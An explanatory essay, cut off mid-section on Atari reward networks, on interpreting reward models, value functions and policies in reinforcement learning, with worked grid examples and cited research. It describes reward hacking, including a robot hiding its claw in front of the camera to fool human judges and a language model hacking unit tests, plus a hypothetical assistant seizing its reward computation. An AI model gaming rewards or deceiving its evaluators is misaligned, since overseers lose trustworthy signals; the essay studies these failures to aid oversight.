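# Explaining what a reward model values and why a policy acted

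## Rewards, value functions and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. The system acts, receives a number after each action, and changes over many repetitions so that its actions bring higher totals. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and the part of the system that chooses actions is the policy. Many systems also have a value function, or critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come.

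We can try to predict what such a system will do by explaining any of these three parts. Interpretability research, which studies what trained neural networks compute and how, has tools for each. Researchers disagree about which part most deserves the effort, and the choice matters because one part can be sound while another is faulty.

### An agent in a grid

As an example, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

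The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts, a rule for what each action leads to, a discount factor and a reward function. In the grid, the state s is the square the agent occupies, and the action a is up, down, left or right. A transition is one move from s, by action a, to the next state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each transition a number, which is 1 if s′ is the goal square and 0 otherwise.

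The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value Vπ(s) of a state s is the expected return when starting from s and following π.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is two steps from the goal. Under the optimal policy, its first move earns a reward of 0 and its second earns 1, so the value of its current square is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The reward for leaving that square is 0, whichever way the agent goes. The value is 1 one step from the goal and 0.81 three steps away. Value therefore rises as the agent approaches the goal from any direction, even though only reaching the goal is rewarded.

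Value also depends on the policy. If the agent walks in circles and never arrives, the value of the same square is 0, even though the reward function is unchanged. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. Two steps from the goal, Q is 0.9 for a step towards it and 0.729 for a step away, because the detour delays the reward by two moves. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q.

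People do not always keep these terms separate. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorted 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour and found that "reward" could mean the probability that a task had succeeded, a percentage of completion, a preference score or an expected return, which is a value. An explanation of any trained "reward model" therefore has to start with what its number represents.

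### Learning a reward from comparisons

The grid's reward function fits in one line of code. Nobody can write such a line for scrambling an egg or giving helpful advice, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. A reward model is a reward function, usually a neural network, learned from human comparisons like these or from ratings or demonstrations.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work for large neural networks. Their system showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better one. To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward that the network assigns to clip A. The model then takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be

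P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If clip A ends at the goal square for a total of 1 and clip B earns 0, the predicted preference for A is about 73%. With a reward of 5 at the goal it would be over 99%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both totals changes nothing.

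The reward model then stands in for the missing reward function. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the agent acted, the reward model scored each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to raise the total score. Throughout training, a human compared new clips of the agent's behavior. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The new clips were necessary because when the researchers gathered all comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

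For language models, people compare answers instead of clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They split each ranking into pairs and used these to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The policy was GPT-3, an early large language model, which they had first trained on answers written by people. In each episode, the policy wrote one answer and received its score from the reward model. The PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm then made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grew as the policy moved further from its starting point, because a policy optimized too heavily against an imperfect reward model ends up exploiting its errors. The value function started from the reward model's weights,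 so the two networks were nearly alike at first and then learned different things.

Bradley-Terry training is still the typical way to build a learned reward for language models, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes other rewards, which come from automatically checking a mathematical answer or a program, or from a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model marks one by one. Developers can also train the policy directly on the preference pairs, as Yu, Wan and colleagues explain in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and then there is no separate reward network to inspect.

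Physical robots complicate the second half of the procedure, because PPO needs far more trials than a real arm can perform. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people compare recordings of a robot arm doing tasks such as setting a table. The annotators chose their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and a Bradley-Terry model learned a score for each. The researchers then trained the policy on recorded attempts, with the scores as an extra input, and set that input high at run time. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) generated many of their comparisons automatically, for instance by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one, or a video with a partly rewound copy of itself.

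The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong. Consider two clips from the grid in which the agent never reaches the goal, but walks straight towards it in the first and away from it in the second. The true reward is 0 in both, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, yet most people would choose the first. A network fitted to their choices has to give some reward for getting closer to the goal. Something similar happened in the driving game Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues' labelers favoured any progress towards passing other cars. The agent trained on their choices outscored one trained on the game's real reward.

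### Different numbers, same optimal policy

A learned reward may therefore look quite unlike the intended one. Sometimes the difference is harmless, and there is an exact result about when. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what one can add to a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975.) Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

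R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof takes a few lines. Along an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term except the last, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless episode, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0 as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a finite episode, the rule is to set the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

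Positive rescaling multiplies all rewards by a number λ > 0. This multiplies every policy's return by λ, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

In the grid, the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, and γ is again 0.9. The Q columns give values under optimal play after the move.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps away, towards the goal | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
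| Two steps away, away from the goal | 0 | −0.7 | 0.729 | 2.729 |
| One step away, into the goal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One step away, back out | 0 | −0.8 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

Although the rewards have little in common, the gap between the good move and the bad one is the same in both Q columns, at 0.171 two steps from the goal and 0.19 one step away. If the optimal value function itself is used as the potential, the optimal value of every state becomes 0, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In the grid, every good move, including the last one into the goal, then earns 0 and every bad move earns a small penalty, so a plot of the reward would not show where the goal is.

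Shaping can make a reward function hard to interpret by looking at it. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) plotted a grid reward with a 1 in the top right corner, then the same reward with shaping added. Only the first plot is readable at a glance, though both rewards have the same optimal policy. Jenner and Gleave also caution that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so training on two equivalent rewards may still produce different policies.

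Conversely, Ng and colleagues showed that any addition to the reward that isn't based on a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environment. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square is identical to a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner while the goal is in that corner. But no potential turns one into the other in general, and once the goal moves, the two rewards have different optimal paths.

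### Attribution

A reward function's outputs show what it scores highly but not which features of the input it responds to. Attribution addresses this by dividing responsibility for one output of a network among its inputs or internal parts. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied three basic forms of attribution to reward networks. One of these networks was for an agent that earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block in a grid, and it received the grid as a small greyscale image.

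The gradient method computes how fast the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A saliency map shows these results drawn over the image. A gradient describes only tiny changes around one input, so it may not show what would happen if the goal block vanished.

Occlusion makes larger changes to the image. The researcher blurs one patch, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Michaud and colleagues preferred occlusion for video games, where important features cover many pixels and no single pixel matters much.

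A counterfactual input is one that the researcher builds by hand to test a specific guess. If the network rewards arrival at the goal, deleting the goal block from the image should bring the output down to 0. Such inputs take more work to make than a map. Michaud and colleagues used the maps to form hypotheses and the hand-built inputs to check them.

All three forms work equally well on a value estimate or the probability of an action, but on a reward function they are affected by the shaping problem. With the distance potential in the table, the reward function's output depends on the agent's position in every square, so a saliency map could highlight the agent wherever it is, even though the added terms don't change which policy is best.

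### Two ways to go wrong

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Suppose the goal square is in the top right corner of every training grid. A policy that heads for the corner receives the same reward as one that heads for the goal, so training does not favor either policy. If the goal is then moved to the bottom left, an agent that learned to head for the corner still takes the shortest route there and receives no reward. Inspecting the reward function would reveal no fault. The best-known experimental case comes from the video game CoinRun.

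Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the reward to get high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Klassen quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1, a move in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One move forward and one back then give a total reward of 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair enough times collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Potential shaping removes this flaw, because the move back then loses the 3 that the move forward gained.

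## Choosing which one to explain

Few overseers have time to check every part of a trained system, so they must decide where to look first. They can start with the reward function if they suspect it is flawed, as with the bicycle, or with the policy if they suspect it learned the wrong goal from a sound reward, as with the agent that headed for the corner. A system can also have both faults, or neither. In the table, a policy "pursues" a reward if it keeps choosing actions that the reward scores highly, even in situations that did not occur in training.

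| | The policy pursues the reward | The policy pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward is right** | The agent finds the goal wherever it is. Explanations of both parts should turn up nothing wrong. | Goal misgeneralization: the goal has moved and the agent still goes to the corner. Only an explanation of the policy can reveal this. |
| **The reward is wrong** | Reward hacking: the bicycle circles its starting point. An explanation of the reward can reveal the flaw before training, and an explanation of the policy can show that it exploits the flaw. | The policy never found the flaw, or it learned some other goal. It takes an explanation of the reward to find the flaw and one of the policy to find the goal. |

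Training scores do not show which cell a system is in, because the corner-seeking agent earns full reward in every training grid, and a hacking agent may earn more than an honest one.

The case in the bottom right cell can be harmless, though it sounds like the worst. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an analysis of which motivations training favours, many language models probably finish training without learning certain hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them. An overseer who read only the reward function would find a real flaw and predict behaviour that the policy does not show. The policy could still learn that behaviour with more training.

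### The case for the reward

Michaud and colleagues' general reason for starting with the reward is that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. They borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport. They expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable, because the agents' methods may become much harder to follow while what people want stays about as complicated or grows more complicated only slowly.

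There are also practical reasons to explain the reward function. An overseer can examine it before anyone trains a policy on it. Examining it also helps locate the fault when a policy trained on a learned reward behaves badly, because the behaviour alone often does not show whether the reward was wrong or the learning algorithm failed to find a good policy for it.

The simplicity argument is about goals, but the overseer has to examine a network. A language reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, and it can be as large as the policy it trains. Its task is not obviously easier, either. "Prefer correct proofs" is a short description of a goal, but a network that scores proofs must be able to tell a correct one from a subtly broken one, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write them. A short goal does not guarantee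 a simple network even in a toy setting, since one of Michaud and colleagues' grid networks learned a different rule from the one that had produced its training data.

The argument is partly right. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so an overseer can change a detail of the answer and see how much the score changes. This is easier than tracking how a policy's probabilities shift over all possible texts. The argument is strongest when the reward is a short program, such as one that compares the final answer to a math problem with the correct one, because anyone who knows the programming language can read it. But such a program leaves little to interpret, and most of what the overseer doesn't know is about the policy.

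### The case for the policy

Users interact with the policy, and in most systems the reward function has no further role once training ends. One exception is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The reward model helps choose every answer that users see, so it needs checking as part of the deployed system.

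A more fundamental argument is that training on a reward need not produce a policy that aims at it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made this case for policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO. In their basic form, they change the policy's parameters θ after an action a in state s by an amount proportional to

A(s, a) · ∇θ log π(a | s).

The first factor, the advantage A, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The second is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The reward enters only through A, where it sets the size and sign of the change. The formula does not require the policy to receive the reward as an input or to represent it.

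Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, perhaps something like "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". Those computations need not involve the button. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environments, an agent selected for reaching the goal is equally selected for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

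Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. On this view, an overseer with a perfect explanation of the reward function would know which behaviour training strengthened, but not what the policy will seek when circumstances change.

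### Replies to the essay

One reply is that rewards are flawed in practice, and an agent that aims at the reward benefits from the flaws. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong. Training favours an agent that aims at reward because it passes even the wrong tests, which an agent that aims only to write correct code fails. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal and doesn't require the agent to reason further about why a high score would be useful.

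These points make reward-seeking plausible, but other motivations can earn just as much reward. An agent that wants long-term power can do so if it reasons that a high score will get it deployed. So can an agent with a collection of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of training task. *The behavioral selection model* includes all three among the motivations that can get the highest possible score in its simplified picture of training.

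Whether a policy learns to follow reward also depends on its architecture. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a discussion prompted by Turner's essay, describes an agent that chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. A simple network with no input learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if someone swaps the rewards after training. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead learn to follow the reward if it receives its reward history as input and is trained with the same algorithm while the rewards swap from time to time. After training, when its weights are frozen, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times, receiving nothing, and changing to the other one. Turner's formula is still correct for this network, but it doesn't describe what the trained network computes.

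Large language models differ from both, because they have read about reward and reinforcement learning before this kind of training begins. Turner originally doubted that an agent would think about reward early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts, but accepted in 2025 that pretraining makes this possible. *Physics of RL* (2026) reports that such reasoning has already emerged in training without anyone planning it, and uses a toy mathematical model to work out when it should spread. Thinking about how the grader works can help in many environments, whereas a narrow trick may work in only one. If this habit gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the narrow tricks do, then more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out. Both conditions are assumptions, and nobody has yet checked the model against real training runs.

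Part of the disagreement is about what "seeking reward" means. A comment on *Physics of RL* describes a hypothetical health assistant whose reward is calculated from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. One policy takes over the computer that calculates the reward and sets the reward as high as it will go. Another leaves the calculation alone and forces the user to exercise all day. Turner's essay is mainly about the takeover. Its argument does not rule out the forced exercise, which an overseer could have anticipated by reading the reward function.

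In his review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi argues that it is not true by definition that a trained agent aims at reward, but that it may well turn out to be true of particular agents. This seems right to me, apart from his example of Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of hacking unit tests, which he counts as reward-seeking. Turner would call it an unintended solution to the task, and the behaviour alone fits either description.

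### Many rewards fit one policy

If the policy is what matters, an overseer could try to infer the reward it pursues from its behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does. But researchers have known since Ng and Russell's work in 2000 that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is much worse when the agent may also plan badly. The paper describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π.

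An agent that walks straight to the goal square could therefore be any of the following:

- an agent that wants to reach the goal and plans well
- an agent that wants nothing and makes these moves regardless
- an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each move it in fact makes, and looks only one move ahead
- an agent that wants to avoid the goal and always chooses the worst plan for doing so

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not by itself lead to the right one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A few extra lines of code can turn any pair that fits the behaviour into the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The agent that wants nothing comes close to this minimum, since its planner is just the policy. A realistic account of someone's wishes and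 biases contains more information, so it needs a longer program. The program for the agent with opposite wishes is only two minus signs longer than the realistic one. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly.

Watching the agent in more environments does not remove this ambiguity, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. An assumption about the planner does help. If we assume that the grid agent plans competently, moving the goal away from the corner lets us distinguish an agent that wants the goal from one that wants the corner. The definition of goal misgeneralization includes this assumption in the word "competent".

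How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the overseer will use the answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each demonstration or comparison as a constraint, and call the rewards that satisfy all of them the feasible set. They choose the action plan whose loss is smallest under the worst reward in that set. Say the goal was always in the corner, so "reach the goal" and "reach the corner" are both feasible. If the overseer only wants to copy the agent in the same grid, it doesn't matter which is right, and the loss is 0. But suppose the goal moves to the opposite corner, and the episode is just long enough to reach one of the two squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the correct one. Committing to either square risks losing the whole reward. Tossing a coin between them loses half on average, whichever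 reward is right, and no plan can guarantee a smaller loss. A loss that large means the overseer needs more evidence, such as a demonstration with the goal somewhere else.

### One reward can train different policies

We also can't infer the policy from the reward, even when training goes well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows why with a policy that chooses among three actions. Each action has a parameter, and the policy-gradient update to that parameter is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage.

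Suppose two of the actions complete the task and earn a reward of 1, while the third fails and earns 0. The policy starts with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%. Its average reward is 0.3, so both successful actions have an advantage of 0.7. The updates are proportional to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the first and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the second. The first action's update is twice as large only because that action was initially more common. Its lead grows at every step until it crowds out the equally good second action. When training uses small random samples, as it does in practice, luck in the first few steps can decide which action dominates.

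Geodesic then replaced the actions with two motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Three simulated runs started with different mixtures of the two. Their training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Studying the reward function could not have distinguished these runs, because the reward was the same in all three. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that in real systems, too, near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment.

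The starting point can even outweigh a difference in reward, at least for a while. Geodesic considered a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks, and a hack that always works. If the hack was rare enough at the start, the policy learned the honest solution first, then moved to the hack with enough further training. Geodesic does not offer these toy models as proof that language models behave this way, but they do show that predicting the result requires knowing where training started and when it stopped, as well as the reward function.

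### When the policy contains the reward

There is a special case in which the two objects nearly coincide. It arises from the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

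π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the aim, which becomes −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

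The unknown Z(x) is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Suppose β = 0.1, and the log ratio of new to old probability is 5 higher for answer A than for answer B. The reward gap is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer A about 62% of the time. The policy has shifted much further than that, since a log-ratio difference of 5 multiplies its odds of producing A over B by e⁵, or about 148.

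The answer a policy gives most often may not be the one its reward favours, so the comparison with the reference is essential. If B was 1,000 times as likely as A before training, it is still almost 7 times as likely afterwards, although A has the higher reward. Because Z(x) is unknown, the formula only works for comparing answers to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this identity. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], called the implicit reward, and adjusts the policy until the predicted preferences fit people's choices. An overseer with access to both π and π_ref can calculate the implicit reward for any answer.

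However, one can calculate the implicit reward for any policy, whether or not training reached the optimum, and the result is always the reward for which that policy would have been optimal. If training stops when the log ratios of A and B differ by 2, the implicit gap is 0.2, even though the reward model's gap is 0.5. If a policy has learned the wrong goal, its implicit reward favours that goal, and the fault looks like a preference in the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the formula gives a unique answer (up to a constant for each prompt) by assuming a planner that solves the penalised problem perfectly.

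DPO's training data also constrain only the differences in implicit reward between answers that people compared. Training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, so their implicit reward rises even though nobody judged them. It is safest to treat the implicit reward as a description of how training changed the policy, and to check it against a separate reward model if there is one.

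### The value function

A value function depends on both the reward and the policy, which makes its output ambiguous. A value of 0 may mean that no reward is within reach, or that the policy will never walk to a nearby goal. The critic can also be wrong, since it is usually a network trained on past episodes. If the goal was always in the corner during training, the critic may keep predicting high returns near the corner after the goal has moved.

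An overseer can separate these possibilities by changing one part at a time. To test the critic's prediction, the overseer can run the policy from the square and add up the actual rewards. To find out whether reward was available, the overseer can run a better policy from the same square with the same reward function.

Some networks that people call reward models are closer to value functions. The Bradley-Terry model in the previous section assumed that people compare the total reward in two clips. They may instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible play, which researchers call its regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result that if people judge by regret but engineers train the network as if they judged by total reward, the network learns the optimal advantage function. This function is the value of taking an action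 minus the value of the state under optimal play. Two steps from the goal, it gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for a step towards the goal and 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171 for a step away. These advantages are a good guide to action in this grid, but they depend on the route to the goal. If someone builds a wall across that route, the advantages will be wrong even though the original reward function is still correct.

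The value function matters most when a system uses it to choose actions. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches through possible moves and uses a value network to estimate how promising the resulting positions are, so an error in that network can directly change the next move. PPO also trains a value function, called the critic, but it can influence the policy's behaviour only through training, and developers can discard it before deployment.

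## Inspecting a reward model learned from human labels

An overseer who starts by checking the reward needs to know how people's judgements became numbers. Robot manipulation is an easy example to follow because both the labels and the mistakes appear on video. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind wanted a robot arm to place a green block on a red one, guided by camera images. They asked people to label recordings and trained a network on the labels.

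### Sketching a reward

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) presents a labelling method called reward sketching. An annotator moves through a video of one attempt and draws a curve below it. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot seems to be to finishing the task at that moment. The annotator draws the curve into a green band at the top only when the task is done. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

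Annotators agreed about which moments of an episode were better than others, but they used the scale differently. The researchers therefore did not train the network to copy the height of the curve. They trained it mainly on the order of the frames within each episode. Write s(x) for the sketched value of a frame x and r(x) for the network's output. For any two frames x₁ and x₂ of one episode where the sketch puts x₂ more than 0.2 above x₁, the ranking loss is

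L_rank = max{0, r(x₁) − r(x₂) + 0.1}.

This hinge loss is 0 when the network scores x₂ at least 0.1 higher than x₁, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Suppose the sketch is at 0.3 when the gripper touches the block and at 0.6 when the gripper lifts it. The loss is 0.05 if the network scores these frames 0.50 and 0.55, and 0 if it scores them 0.50 and 0.65.

Another hinge loss fixes what counts as success:

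L_success = max{0, 0.9 − r(x)} if s(x) > 0.85, and max{0, r(x) − 0.7} if s(x) < 0.85.

A frame that the annotator marked as finished should score at least 0.9, and any other frame at most 0.7. The total loss is L_rank + 10 L_success, so a mistake about success adds ten times as much to the loss as an equally large mistake about order.

The team sketched 1,201 episodes for stacking, 894 for lifting the green block and 585 for lifting a cloth, and kept about a tenth of them for validation. The trained network then scored all the recordings, including attempts at other tasks, which came to about 193 hours for the two block tasks. A policy learned from the scored recordings without practising on the robot, which is called batch or offline reinforcement learning.

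On the real robot, the final policies lifted the green block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%. With less familiar objects in harder positions, the rates were 80% and 40%. With green objects that had never appeared in training, they were 50% and 40%. Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a 20-point gap may be a difference of only two trials.

Cabi and colleagues expected sketching to fail on tasks where speed matters and on cyclic movements such as walking, where no moment of the stride is closer to the goal than another.

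### Delusions

The first policies were much worse than the final ones. They often exploited what the team called delusions, which are high rewards for unwanted behaviour. Delusions appeared while the labelled episodes covered too few kinds of situation, so the network's reward predictions for other situations were unreliable.

The researchers found delusions by running the policy on the robot and watching it. An annotator then sketched some of the episodes in which a delusion appeared. The team retrained the reward model, scored the recordings again and trained a new policy. Each task usually took two or three cycles. The first of three successive stacking policies picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

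The rollout method trains a policy on the learned reward and observes its behavior. It finds the flaws that matter most, because a policy is already exploiting them. But each round requires training a new policy and running it on the robot, and a flaw that didn't come up with this policy can still affect the next one.

### Comparing the prediction with the sketch

An easier check is to plot the network's predicted reward over a person's sketch for an episode held out of the training data. If the prediction rises while the arm moves away from the block, or passes 0.9 before the blocks touch, the overseer knows which frames to examine.

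The sketched and predicted curves need not have the same height. Under the ranking loss, a sketch that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 agrees perfectly with a prediction that goes from 0.5 to 0.65. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, avoided the problem of scale by labelling each frame as solved or not solved. In its simulations, imperfect reward models could still produce useful policies, although ordinary accuracy measures helped identify the better models.

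However, a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up rewards, so the size of each reward affects behaviour even when the rewards are in the right order. Suppose the network gives 0.7 to a frame in which the robot holds the green block just above the red one, 0.9 to a finished stack and 0.2 to a block that has fallen out of reach. These values can satisfy both losses. If letting go succeeds with probability p, the robot's expected reward for each remaining step is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), ignoring discounting. That is more than 0.7 only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. A less reliable robot would get more reward by holding the block in the air until time ran out, even though the predicted curve has the right shape.

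Researchers now make the same comparison for reward models that judge many tasks from a video and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) shows that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt at pulling out a drawer that had stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot had opened the drawer. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5, and the models tended to judge an attempt successful when the evidence was unclear.

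Comparing a reward model with its human labels cannot show that the labels are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged it from a single camera. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A reward model that gave this behavior a high score would agree with the human labels. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

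Agreement also does not show why the network gave a frame its score. If two features always occur together in the recordings, the curve is the same whichever one the network uses.

### A reward for hiding the goal

Michaud and colleagues showed how to identify which feature a reward network uses, without having to train a policy. They used an 11-by-11 grid in which the goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward network received images from before and after each move. They fitted it directly to the true reward on moves made by an expert policy, which is easier than learning from inconsistent human labels.

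The true rule needs both images, because it finds the goal in the image from before the move and checks whether the agent covers that square afterwards. But for six different moves, the gradient maps were bright almost only in the image from after the move. The network could hardly be following the true rule if it made so little use of the earlier image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This shortcut always works in this grid, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent stands on it.

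They tested the guess with images that could not occur in the game.

| Hand-made change | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | large negative number |

The first two results fit the guess, but the negative number means the guess needs refining. The network penalized visible goal blocks, with the penalty cancelling out to 0 when there was one, rather than simply detecting an empty grid. Comparing predicted and true rewards on ordinary moves would not have revealed this, since the two matched closely.

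To test whether the wrong rule would produce a bad policy, Michaud and colleagues built a version of the grid with a goal in both corners. On this grid, the network's outputs were wrong nearly everywhere. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values for other moves. Even so, a policy trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

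The flaw would matter in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagined one with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of 0.

### The score display in Seaquest

The same team also examined reward networks for two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and in Seaquest, they steer a submarine. The true reward was 1 whenever the player scored a point. Each network received the four latest frames, and the researchers tested it with occlusion, blurring one region at a time.

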